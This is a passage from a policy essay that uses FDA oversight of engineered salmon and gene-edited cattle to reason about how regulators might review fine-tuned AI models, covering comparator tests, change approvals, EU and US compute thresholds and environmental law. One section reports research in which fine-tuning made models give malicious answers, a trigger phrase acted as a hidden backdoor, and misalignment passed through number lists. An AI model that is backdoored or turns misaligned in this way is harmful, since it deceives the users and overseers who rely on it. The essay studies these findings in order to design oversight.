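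When a regulator approves a product before resolving its doubts, as the FDA partly did with the salmon, the follow-up studies may still be unfinished years later. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

### "As safe as" for a fine-tuned model

Some of the FDA's steps would be easier for a model than for a fish. For example, copies of a model's weights do not mutate. The difficult part is checking for unintended changes. The natural test is to compare the modified model with the original, as the FDA did when it assessed the salmon as food.

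Suppose a regulator gives both models the same set of dangerous or delicate requests. Let *p*₀ be the share that the original handles badly, and *p*₁ the share for the modified version. The applicant has to show that

*p*₁ − *p*₀ < *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest increase the regulator will accept. This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which an applicant can achieve simply by running too few tests.

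Models can be tested far more times than fish because each test costs so little. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below roughly 3/*n*. For 3,000 requests that limit is 0.1 percent. For 12 fish it is about 22 percent, though the approximation, which is rough for such small numbers, gives 25. But a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time and receives a million such requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day.

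The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and some users search hard for other requests that get around a model's safeguards. This problem does not arise with jaw deformities in salmon, which nobody is trying to cause.

A good study would need more than one comparator, as the salmon study did. The equivalent of the ordinary triploid fish is a third copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on unrelated, harmless material. If that copy gets worse too, fine-tuning itself caused the problem, not the applicant's data.

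### What fine-tuning changes by accident

The side effects in experiments much like this can be large. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The training data contained nothing about ethics or politics. Afterward, the model gave malicious or disturbing answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no such answers. A version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates of up to 50 percent in some models.

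The controls are the most useful part for a regulator. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on secure code did not change this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had given a good reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change. The apparent intention behind it also mattered, and an inspector who read only the code would have missed that difference.

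Two further results show how a comparator test could fail. The altered models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would have missed much of the problem. The team also trained a version to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave the disturbing answers mainly when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal.

Other teams have found similar effects with smaller alterations and more innocent data:

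- Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical, financial and sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time. A single low-rank adapter of the smallest possible size (rank one, meaning one column in *B* and one row in *A*) was enough.
- Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a model with a fondness for owls write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named owls as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misaligned behavior passed through number lists in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share the same original.
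- Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an earlier study, trained a small Llama 2 chat model on everyday instructions that nobody had chosen to cause harm. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1 percent to about 16 percent.

The medical experiment is uncomfortably similar to the case of the hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes. The hospital could not rule out the same outcome by testing only medical questions, although ordinary notes are not deliberately bad advice and nothing in these experiments suggests that a careful hospital would get that outcome.

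The danger may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, and newer ones may respond differently. The damage can also be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues restored normal behavior by training the model further on a few hundred good examples. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that tracked the change. A regulator might one day be able to measure this pattern as well as the model's answers.

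For now, these results support both the animal scientists' complaint and the critics' complaint. No finite test can exclude every side effect of a fine-tune. But even small, narrow changes can cause side effects, so a regulator could not presume that a modified model is equivalent to its original.

### When the original is not safe

The test measures only the danger that a modification adds, so it is adequate only if the original is acceptably safe. If the original model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, a fine-tuned version that gives the same help would pass, because it is as safe as the original. The test was acceptable for the salmon, which had a trusted baseline. Every farmed salmon sold in the United States must also meet the same limits on drug residues and toxic substances.

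The comparison can also mislead when a modification makes the model more capable. Suppose the original and the fine-tuned version both comply with 1 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. The formula above would show no difference between them. But if the original writes code that doesn't work and the new version writes code that does, the new version's failures do much more harm. A regulator would have to compare the severity of the failures as well as count them.

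If each new version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten rounds of fine-tuning could make a model ten points worse without any version failing its test. Comparing every version with the first reviewed model would prevent this, but only if someone has reviewed an original model.

The FDA's handling of vitamin B6 suggests a better design. A regulator could compare a modified model with the original to find out what had changed, but judge the most serious dangers against a fixed limit that applies to every model. A fine-tuned model that exceeded the limit would fail even if the original also exceeded it.

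That would close the gap in the standard but could put the burden of proof on companies poorly placed to meet it. AquaBounty did not have to prove that ordinary salmon is safe to eat, but a small company that fine-tunes an unreviewed model would in effect have to review the whole model, with less money than the original developer and probably without access to its training data or test results.

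## Which later changes need a new approval

The FDA's 2015 approval of AquaBounty's salmon named one hatchery, on Prince Edward Island, and one farm, in Panama. The company could not raise the fish for the American market anywhere else without asking the FDA.

Developers change AI models much more often than companies move fish farms, so a regulator that reviewed models would constantly have to decide which changes require a new review. Animal drug law has detailed rules for this, and recent AI rules take several other approaches.

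### Supplemental applications

A company that wants to change something in an approved product files a supplemental application, which keeps the original approval and asks the FDA to amend it. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved application*, the government's online text of the regulation as of June 2026, sorts manufacturing changes by how likely they are to harm the quality of the drug:

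- If a change has a substantial potential to do harm, the company must wait for approval before it sells anything made that way.
- If the potential is moderate, the company files a supplement and may start selling 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency replies that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
- If the potential is minimal, the company describes the change in an annual report.

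The company makes the first judgment about which group a change belongs to, but it must assess the effects of every change before selling the result. Any new intended use needs approval in advance.

Changes that make a product safer can take effect sooner. A company may add a quality test as soon as the FDA receives the supplement, and it must add a new safety warning to the label immediately. An AI regulator would need a similar rule, because a developer who learns of a way around its safety classifier should be able to fix the problem before an application is approved. Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable would probably qualify, since blocking a larger number of harmless requests made the model less useful without making it less safe.

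AquaBounty had less discretion under the conditions specific to the salmon. The FDA's *Appendix A* (2018), the updated list of those conditions, requires a supplement before the company changes its production, facilities, equipment or operating procedures. The exceptions are minor changes, such as to feed or water temperature, that the FDA has agreed to in advance.

AquaBounty applied to add the Indiana farm on 22 December 2017, and the FDA approved the supplement on 26 April 2018. The approval letter describes the construct and the fish in the same words as before and adds one more place to raise the fish. The FDA also made a new environmental finding, limited to the conditions AquaBounty described.

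Even an improvement to the laboratory test that identifies the fish needed a supplement. In December 2018 the FDA approved new primers for the test, the short pieces of DNA that find the construct in a sample. It asked for no new studies of the fish's health, its safety as food or its growth, because the original evidence remained valid.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) draws this distinction in general terms. Category I includes adding a manufacturer or changing a testing method, while Category II covers supplements that may require FDA to re-review safety or effectiveness data. Some Category II changes need a new application, and FDA's *CVM GFI #191 Changes to Approved NADAs* gives guidance on which ones.

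An AI regulator could use the same distinction. Moving a model to another data center probably leaves the old test results valid, so a short notice might be enough. Fine-tuning the model puts at least some of those results in doubt.

A new alteration normally needs a new application, because it counts as a separate article. A second added gene would usually need its own approval, and so would a competitor's version of the same fish. The FDA cannot rely on one company's data to approve another company's product, although what its reviewers learned the first time may speed up the second review. If an AI regulator followed this rule, two hospitals that fine-tuned the same model on similar notes would each have to submit their own evidence.

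### Breeding and stability

A living product can also change without anyone intending it. In its 2010 briefing packet, the FDA asked for a plan to ensure that the animals a company sells remain equivalent to the ones the agency reviewed. If tests had shown a change in the position, orientation or number of copies of the salmon's construct, AquaBounty would have had to consult the FDA about regenerating the line, possibly through another supplement. The company had to keep frozen sperm at two locations so that it could regenerate the line.

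According to the FDA, a breeder may cross an animal that carries an approved alteration with an unaltered animal, or with one that carries another approved alteration, without a new approval, as long as nobody claims a new use for the offspring. This rule would not have helped salmon farmers much, because the approved fish were effectively sterile and AquaBounty's approval set the breeding method.

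Breeding can still produce animals without the trait that the regulator reviewed. In some cattle, one copy of an edited gene is enough to give the animal a short, "slick" coat. If a breeder mates two animals with one copy each, about a quarter of the calves should inherit no copy and grow an ordinary coat.

If an alteration switches a gene off completely, a later mutation next to it is not a significant change as long as the gene stays off. But if the alteration replaces a single building block of a protein, a mutation that replaces the same building block again is significant, even if it changes only one DNA letter.

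Developers can do something like crossbreeding by attaching two low-rank adapters to the same base model, which then runs on

*W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂.

If a regulator had approved two adapters separately, the FDA's rule would allow combining them without a new approval. That seems too lenient for models. Breeders have long combined traits and know roughly what to expect. With models, one adapter might slightly weaken the refusals while the other adds knowledge of chemistry, and a regulator that tested them separately could miss their combined effect.

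### The three tiers

The FDA does not put every altered animal through full approval. Its 2024 guidance sets up three categories:

| Category | What the developer does before sale | Which alterations it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Those in laboratory animals such as mice, and in insects and other non-food animals that another agency regulates |
| 2 | Sends data on the risks, so that the FDA can decide whether to ask for an application | Some that resemble natural or conventionally bred variants, and others case by case |
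| 3 | Wins approval | The rest, including the salmon's |

Category 2 has two defined routes. One is for alterations equivalent to DNA that already occurs in food animals of the same species with a history of safe use. The other is for alterations that conventional breeding could theoretically produce. These must also have no expected effect on the composition of the food, no health-related purpose and no identified risk of concern. The second route excludes genes inserted from another species, so it would not have helped AquaBounty.

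For other alterations, the FDA considers factors such as whether an escaped animal would pose more risk to the environment than an unaltered one. It allowed the glowing aquarium fish on this basis. The agency aims to answer Category 2 requests within 180 days, and it may move types of alteration from Category 3 to Category 2 as it learns more about them. It has also drafted guidance that would apply the Category 2 approach to animals altered to serve as models of disease.

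The guidance states that the FDA generally does not base these decisions on "the size or type of the genomic alteration". *New Livestock Biotechnology Guidance Misses the Mark*, a critique by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors new technology, objects that the guidance's definitions do exactly that. They distinguish inserted genes from deletions, and changes that breeding could have produced from those it could not. The Institute wants the FDA to look at the animal's traits and their risks instead.

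The criticism seems right about the definitions. The FDA could answer that similarity to conventional breeding is a rough sign of how well people understand a change. But conventional breeding has also produced harmful foods, such as a potato with high levels of solanine.

The Breakthrough Institute also complains that Category 2 still requires a lot of data, whereas the Department of Agriculture fully exempts many comparable plants. The institute counts only three uses of enforcement discretion between 2003 and 2024: laboratory animals, glowing fish and the slick cattle.

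### The slick cattle

Acceligen, a subsidiary of Recombinetics, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to give beef calves a slick coat, which helps cattle tolerate heat. The edit shortens a protein that responds to the hormone prolactin. Natural mutations shorten the same protein in several tropical breeds.

In March 2022 the FDA decided not to require approval for the edited cattle. Its *Risk Assessment Summary* describes a small study in which three of four calves born from treated embryos carried the edit, and one of those three died of heart failure. The FDA traced two genetic markers for the disease to the calf's unedited parents and concluded that the edit was not responsible.

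The FDA analyzed the genome data itself and found a few unintended changes that the company had missed. It did not expect these changes to affect any protein because of where they were in the genome. The edited DNA also did not match the natural mutations letter for letter. The agency still called the edit equivalent to those mutations because it shortened the protein within the same range and produced the same coat.

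Part of the evidence for Acceligen's cattle came from their comparator. The FDA relied on published studies of naturally slick cattle for the claim about heat, whereas AquaBounty had to run a growth study on its own fish.

The 2022 decision covered only the two surviving edited animals and their descendants. FDA's *Risk Assessment Summary* (2025) extended it to new edited animals of any breed of *Bos taurus*, the species of most American cattle. The company can now produce these animals without a separate FDA decision on each one, provided the edit shortens the protein between its 433rd and 497th amino acids. The company must also check the target site and two other places where CRISPR might have made an unwanted change in or near a gene.

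The evidence for this extension included health records on 15 more edited animals. Two cloned Holstein calves died in their first year. The FDA attributed one death to cloning and thought cloning was the more likely cause of the other. A Jersey calf collapsed and died after workers removed its horn buds, and two others had tremors during the procedure but recovered. Nobody found the cause. The FDA still judged the risk low, because nobody had reported similar problems in naturally slick cattle and the company must keep reporting on the animals' health.

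The 2025 decision is more useful for AI because the FDA accepted a way of making and checking animals, not just particular animals. An AI regulator could similarly accept a fine-tuning procedure and a set of tests that every resulting model must pass. This would suit a company that fine-tunes the same base model separately for each customer.

An AI counterpart to the natural mutation is much harder to find. The closest argument is that a modification adds no danger if it only gives a model abilities that people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable when it reported that less capable models could do the same security work. But people had eaten meat from slick cattle for years without known harm, while the existence of another model with a dangerous skill doesn't show that the skill is safe. Each new release would also raise the baseline, so a regulator could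 waive review of a dangerous model only because another company had released one first.

### What a waiver means

The FDA lets an animal through Category 2 by exercising enforcement discretion, so the animal remains legally unapproved. The animal geneticist Alison Van Eenennaam, who criticized the FDA's demands for proof, told the farming news outlet AgNet West that the slick-cattle decision "wasn't an approval, but it wasn't a 'no' either".

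The FDA says that such a decision "is not a finding of 'safety'" under the statute. In its 2022 assessment of the cattle, the agency concluded that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm to people who eat them, but it did not make the formal safety finding that the law requires before an animal drug can be approved.

Approving a drug is a federal action that triggers environmental review. In a 2006 case about the glowing fish, a federal court held that deciding not to enforce a requirement is not such an action. The FDA says it still considers environmental risks when it makes that decision, but it doesn't have to prepare a formal assessment like the one it prepared for the salmon.

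A company with a Category 2 animal also has less protection than one with an approval. The FDA must give notice and offer a hearing to withdraw an approval, but it can reconsider its decision on a Category 2 animal if the risks turn out to be higher, and then expect the company to apply for approval.

I would be easy for customers to misread a similar waiver for an AI model.

If a regulator says it "does not object" to a fine-tuned model, a hospital may assume that somebody has found the model safe, when the regulator may only have decided that a full review was not worth the effort. A regulator that used waivers would need to publish what it had checked, as the FDA did for the cattle.

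### Change control plans for medical software

Medical device law lets a company get some future changes approved in advance. Normally, a company that makes an AI device must file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 amendment, the company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new submission.

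FDA guidance, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of the app that judges whether a mole is likely to be cancer, for example, might plan to retrain it every six months on photographs from newer phones. The protocol could require each new version, before release, to detect at least 95 percent of the cancers in a fixed set of test images and to do no worse than the old version on any skin tone.

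Animal drug law has a similar mechanism, called a comparability protocol. According to the eCFR, a company can use one to propose the tests and passing scores for showing that a particular type of manufacturing change is harmless. If the FDA approves the protocol, it may later accept a less demanding form of reporting for that type of change.

The device rules also guard against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the law allows the new device to be compared only with the version the FDA originally reviewed. This is the same remedy as comparing every fine-tuned model with the first reviewed version.

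A change control plan works well for an app with one task, because the company can say in advance what will change and what a good result looks like. A plan for a frontier model would be harder to write, because developers often train a new version hoping for abilities they cannot list beforehand. The plan could still set limits that no version may exceed, such as a maximum score on a test of cyberattack skills. But it would help only the developer holding the approval, not the thousands of others who might modify published weights.

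### The European Union's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, but it gives providers continuing duties, such as documenting the model and summarizing its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

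The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a downstream modifier as a provider too when the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute one third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

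A modifier that crosses the threshold needs to document only the modification, including any new training data. The guidelines treat the original provider's own later training as part of the same model's life, so the original provider's duties continue no matter how small the update is.

When it published the guidelines, the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the one-third threshold. The threshold is therefore mostly a way to reassure the many companies that fine-tune models on a small scale. It suits that purpose because a company can calculate whether it will stay below the threshold before it starts, without running safety tests or guessing what a regulator will consider significant. But the guidelines are not binding law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

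### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so the developer cannot stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

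So the largest developers write their own test. Outsiders provide some check, because they can read the test and complain if a company ignores it. But a company could choose a test that its usual updates never meet. The FDA also lets drug companies make the first judgment about a change, but it can overrule them, whereas nobody has a comparable power to hold back the release of an AI model.

The California law also does little about downstream modifiers. To count as a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the law's threshold. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power does not qualify.

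New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act mostly follows California's approach. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. This is sensible because distillation can transfer dangerous abilities with much less computing power than the original training.

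### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company fine-tunes it with 3 × 10²². The fine-tuning uses

(3 × 10²²) / (6 × 10²⁵) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percent of the original computing power. The EU threshold for this model is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 670 times what the company used. It would not become a provider.

A fine-tune of 3 × 10²² operations is large by ordinary standards. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that rate, 3 × 10²² operations would be enough to train a model with 200 billion weights on 25 billion tokens, about as much text as a very large library holds. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each, the number of examples it took to misalign GPT-4o, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth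 as many.

Suppose the company chose its 25 billion tokens to teach the model about weaknesses in software. Before the fine-tuning, the model could break into 5 of 100 test networks, and afterward it can break into 40. These scores are invented, but they are consistent with the calculation above. Under the EU threshold, this version would have the same status as one fine-tuned to write better poetry.

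California's law would not cover either version, because the combined total of 6.003 × 10²⁵ operations is below its threshold of 10²⁶. The base model is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the two laws treat it differently. Neither law gives the company that modified the model any duties as a model developer.

The change to the salmon was smaller still. The construct is a few thousand DNA letters long, and an Atlantic salmon's genome has about 3 billion, so it makes up roughly 0.0001 percent of the genome. Triploid fish have three copies of the genome but only one of the construct, so their share is about a third of that. Yet the engineered fish in AquaBounty's growth study weighed 3.6 times as much as the ordinary ones.

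Both cases show that a small share of the computing power or DNA can have a large effect. If the FDA had exempted every alteration of less than a third of the genome, a company could have changed almost a billion letters of DNA without review. The two shares measure different things, so they don't show that the fine-tune is hundreds of times as important as the construct.

The Commission chose the one-third rule to decide who has a provider's duties, and the rule is easy to apply for that purpose. The Commission did not choose it to measure danger, so it would be a mistake to treat a modification below the threshold as safe.

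### Choosing a trigger

| What triggers a review | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Large-scale retraining | Small fine-tunes with large effects, added tools, most distillation |
| Method | Every use of a listed technique, including harmless ones | The same result by another technique |
| Intended use | A new purpose, even if the weights stay the same | Abilities that nobody intended or admits to |
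| Measured capability | A dangerous skill, however the model acquired it | Anything the tests do not cover |

The FDA first considers how a change was made, and counts only changes made with "modern molecular technologies" as intentional genomic alterations. It excludes random mutagenesis followed by selection, so a breeder could cause many unknown mutations at random and keep the animals that grew fastest without needing an animal drug approval. An AI rule that applied only to fine-tuning would have the same weakness, because a developer can also make a model more capable by giving it tools.

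A rule based on intended use would require a new approval if a seller relabeled a general model as a diagnostic tool, while a size threshold would not. The intended-use rule would probably not require one for the security model in the example if the company described it as an assistant for programmers.

Measured capability is the trigger closest to what a regulator cares about, and in the example it is the only one certain to respond to the jump from 5 networks to 40. Its main drawback is that somebody has to test the model to find out whether it needs a review. Testing every harmless fine-tune would be a waste, and a test for cyberattack skills doesn't measure the accidental side effects of fine-tuning.

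A regulator could reduce the cost by using the simpler triggers as a first screen. A company would run a short, fixed set of tests if it fine-tuned a high-risk model on material about a dangerous subject, weakened the model's safeguards, gave it powerful tools or used more than a modest amount of computing power. Only a bad result would lead to a full review. The FDA's Category 2 is somewhat similar, since the agency looks at limited data before deciding whether to ask for an application. As with the categories for animals, developers would probably favor changes that avoid the screen.

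The screen would have to consider the subject of the training material, because a screen based only on computing power would miss a fine-tune on 6,000 examples. It would also depend on people reporting their modifications. A company that sells a modified model under its own name has reasons to report it, but an anonymous person who fine-tunes published weights does not. Before a model's weights are published, the regulator would therefore have to make and test the most worrying modifications itself, and judge the original model partly by how dangerous the modified versions were.

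## Conditions on use and harms to third parties

Wild Atlantic salmon in Maine are endangered, and escaped AquAdvantage salmon could compete with them for food or breed with them. Animal drug law usually deals with harm to the treated animal or to people who eat it, but this harm would fall on the wild salmon. The FDA dealt with the danger mainly by limiting where and how AquaBounty could raise its fish.

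### Containment at the hatchery and the farms

AquaBounty could raise the salmon only in freshwater tanks on land, at sites the FDA had approved. The approval ruled out ocean net pens, the floating enclosures common in salmon farming. The FDA had found that these pens did not consistently stop farmed salmon from escaping.

The fish for market also had to be female and triploid, which made them effectively sterile, but a batch of eggs could be released if at least 95 percent were triploid, so some fish could be fertile. FDA's *Amended Environmental Assessment for Production of AquAdvantage Salmon* (2024) reports that 29 batches from 2017 to 2022 averaged 99.5 percent triploid, and the lowest reached 96.9 percent. Only one batch initially failed, because one of its seven groups of eggs fell short. AquaBounty destroyed that group after consulting the FDA, and chose to destroy the two groups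 it had treated right after the failed one. It then redefined the batch as the four remaining groups, which averaged 99.75 percent triploid, and shipped them to Indiana. This was probably safe, but the approval called for destroying the whole lot after a failure, so whether the four groups could be shipped depended on how the lot was defined.

Sterility alone would not have been enough. The Canadian sites could hold at most about 30 million eggs of the market fish, and if 0.5 percent were fertile, there would be about 150,000 fertile eggs. The hatchery also needed fertile females for breeding. The FDA thought the greatest potential risk to the American environment was an escape of fertile breeding fish from Prince Edward Island.

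The tanks were therefore essential. Water leaving them passed through at least four independent barriers, such as screens and filters, and staff inspected the equipment daily. The estuary near the Bay Fortune hatchery is also too salty for salmon under about 100 grams, but larger ones could survive there.

Some commenters wanted the FDA to calculate how often each barrier would fail. The agency replied that AquaBounty had assumed any one of them might fail and had added others to compensate. Testing the barriers until they broke could also have released fish. Relying on several barriers is sensible as long as they fail independently. If each of four barriers failed 1 percent of the time, all four would then fail together once in 100 million times. But a flood or a careless worker could defeat several at once, which would make a joint failure much more likely.

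FDA inspectors could enter the sites in Canada and Panama, and AquaBounty had to report a likely escape within 24 hours. In 2018 the FDA changed that deadline to one working day. It also gave the company 3 working days instead of 15 to report an equipment failure that had not let any fish out.

### The finding of no significant impact

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including drug approvals. An agency can begin with an environmental assessment. If it finds no significant effect, it may skip the much longer environmental impact statement.

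In FDA's *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2015), the agency asked how likely the salmon were to escape, to survive and spread, and to reproduce and establish a population. It considered all of this very unlikely. It also asked what the consequences for the United States would be, and used a formula from the National Research Council:

*R* = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H*|*E*).

Here *R* is the risk, *P*(*E*) is the probability of exposure (that the fish reach the environment in question), and *P*(*H*|*E*) is the probability of harm if they do. The FDA reasoned that if exposure is negligible, so is the risk, even if escaped fish would be likely to cause harm.

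The arithmetic is correct, but the formula leaves out how bad the harm would be, and *P*(*E*) grows with production. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious escape each year. Over *n* site-years, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

For one site in one year that is 0.1 percent. For ten sites over twenty years it is about 18 percent.

NEPA does not require a study of effects inside other countries, so the FDA considered Canada and Panama mainly as places from which fish might reach the United States. Canada did its own assessment and found the risk low. The FDA also did not analyze social and economic effects, because it had found no significant physical ones.

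The FDA also considered what might happen if it refused approval. AquaBounty could still have raised the fish abroad, outside the agency's authority, for sale in other markets. The FDA thought escapes would be more likely if those farms had weaker containment than its conditions required.

### Two readings of "safe"

NEPA requires an agency to study environmental harm but does not forbid it to go ahead. Environmental groups therefore also argued that drug law itself barred the approval, because a drug that endangers the environment is not "safe". In *Institute for Fisheries Resources, et al., v. Stephen Hahn, et al* (2019), Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the case for each side.

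The government argued that "safe" covers only the engineered animals and the people who eat them. The statute links the word to "the health of man or animal", and its test is whether a drug is safe "for use" as its label directs. It also has no standard for how much environmental risk is too much, or for weighing that risk against a drug's benefits. Chhabria added that a broad reading might block state lawsuits over environmental damage from approved drugs.

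On the other side, the statute requires the FDA to consider "other relevant factors", which could include the environment. The FDA's own regulations also imply that it can require measures to reduce environmental harm as a condition of approval. If "safe" had the narrow meaning, the agency's authority to ban net pens was unclear.

The government replied that NEPA's paperwork would deter companies from harmful projects, and that the FDA could accept protective conditions if the applicant proposed them. Neither answer persuaded Chhabria. He reasoned that a company could still win approval for a harmful product by completing the paperwork, and he doubted the distinction between imposing a condition and accepting one.

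He still left the question open in 2019 because the parties had not properly explained how their readings fit with NEPA or affected what a court could review. He thought this could matter, since the FDA had considered environmental risk to some extent when it set the conditions for the salmon.

### The ruling of November 2020

Chhabria (2020), in *Institute for Fisheries Resources et al v. Burwell et al*, found that the FDA had studied the chance of escape carefully but had not completed its own formula, because it never properly assessed what would happen to wild salmon if the engineered fish established a population. One scientist had predicted that natural selection would remove the added gene over time. But the gene could spread into the wild stock only through interbreeding, and even a temporary population would compete for food. The FDA's assessment addressed neither the interbreeding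 nor the competition.

Chhabria acknowledged that this could look like a technicality, because the FDA had good evidence that escape was unlikely. His better reason was that the company obviously planned to grow. The FDA had already relied on its first assessment when it approved the Indiana farm, so a gap in that assessment could carry over to every later site.

The FDA lost under the Endangered Species Act for a related reason. This law has a lower threshold than NEPA. An agency must consult experts at the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Marine Fisheries Service, or both if its action "may affect" a protected species at all. The FDA at first thought that its approval might affect endangered salmon. The Fish and Wildlife Service then urged it to change that finding to "no effect", which made formal consultation unnecessary. Chhabria held that the FDA could not defend a finding of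 no effect without examining what the effects would be.

*Genetic Engineering and the Endangered Species Act* (Baptist, Begley and Ross, 2021) warns that opponents can challenge such findings by proposing a chain of events, however improbable. That is a fair concern about the law in general, but in this case the court asked only for a step that the FDA itself had called necessary.

Chhabria then returned to the meaning of "safe" and rejected the FDA's argument that it had to study environmental risks under NEPA but ignore the results when deciding whether to approve the drug. If making a livestock drug would poison the water near the factory and kill the neighbors, the FDA could surely refuse approval, even though the neighbors neither handle the drug nor eat the animals. He concluded that "safe" covers the health of any human or animal, including wild salmon. He did not decide whether it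 also covers environmental damage that affects neither humans nor animals.

Even so, the FDA won this claim, because it had already imposed conditions to prevent escape. Its legal explanation for them was rather strange, because it treated them as protecting the engineered salmon from the wild ones. The law requires manufacturing controls that preserve a drug's "purity", and an engineered fish that escaped and bred with wild ones would put the construct in uncontrolled conditions. Chhabria accepted that the same tanks and barriers also protected the wild salmon.

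Courts usually set aside an unlawful approval, but Chhabria left this one in place while the FDA redid its analysis. The existing conditions kept the short-term risk low. Revoking the approval would presumably have meant destroying all the fish, which seemed wasteful when the FDA might well be able to correct its errors.

The NEPA part of the case would probably be harder to win today. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, and held that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision might lead to. Chhabria's argument about future sites also relied on government-wide regulations that no longer exist. These changes affect his reading of "safe" less, because it depends much less on NEPA.

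### What the FDA found in 2024

The FDA's amended assessment finally estimated the harm that would follow if the salmon reached Maine. These rankings assume that the fish are already there:

| Source of harm | Fish that cannot reproduce | Fertile females |
|---|---|---|
| Mating with wild Atlantic salmon | Low to moderate | High |
| Competition for food | Moderate | High |
| Competition for habitat | Low to moderate | High |
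| Spread of disease | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning of animals that eat them | Negligible | Negligible |

Even sterile fish could do some damage by courting wild salmon and wasting a season's eggs. But this would end when they died, whereas fertile fish could pass on the inserted DNA for generations.

The FDA deliberately ranked many of these harms higher than the evidence seemed to justify. Maine's salmon are so vulnerable that a small disturbance could do irreversible harm. Nobody had directly studied the environmental harm that AquaBounty's fish might do, so the agency had to draw on laboratory studies of related salmon.

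FDA still reached the same outcome. Its *Amended Finding of No Significant Impact (FONSI)* (2024) put the likelihood of exposure at "approaching zero" and concluded that the overall risk was close to zero whatever the probability of harm given exposure, *P*(*H*|*E*). FDA did change its finding on endangered salmon from "no effect" to "may affect" but "not likely to adversely affect", and the National Marine Fisheries Service agreed in April 2024.

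The Center for Food Safety and Earthjustice, which represent critics of the approval, had commented that an earlier draft improved on the 2015 assessment but was still inadequate. They also argued that drug law required the FDA to explain how the salmon would remain environmentally safe as production grew. The final version covered AquaBounty's planned expansion on Prince Edward Island, though any site elsewhere would have needed its own review.

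The new analysis was still worth doing. It documented that the approval depended almost entirely on containment, because the FDA could no longer assume that escaped fish would be harmless. That would have mattered for any proposal to farm the fish near a salmon river.

### Third parties in device law and export law

Many of the worst harms from a frontier model could also fall on people who never use it, such as patients in a hospital whose computers someone attacks with the model's help. The FDA might be able to consider some of these harms under medical device law. The statute requires the FDA to judge safety for the people a device is intended for, but also to weigh "any probable risk of injury or illness from such use", which is not limited to patients. If a diagnostic app missed a contagious disease, the FDA could probably consider the harm to the patient's family, much as Chhabria considered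 the factory's neighbors. But the FDA would find it difficult to apply the phrase to fraud or stolen data, and the law covers only models sold for a medical purpose.

Export law almost always addresses harm to third parties, because it exists to protect national security and foreign policy. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it was worried about people whom foreign military or intelligence agencies might target. But export law doesn't cover the same harm when no foreigner is involved. If an American in Ohio uses a model to attack a hospital there, the law doesn't apply because nothing has been exported.

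NEPA would not fill the gap. It applies to federal actions, and if a developer needs no approval to release a model, there may be no action to study. Even with an approval system, NEPA reviews start from effects on the physical environment, so a review might cover a data center's water use but probably not a cyberattack.

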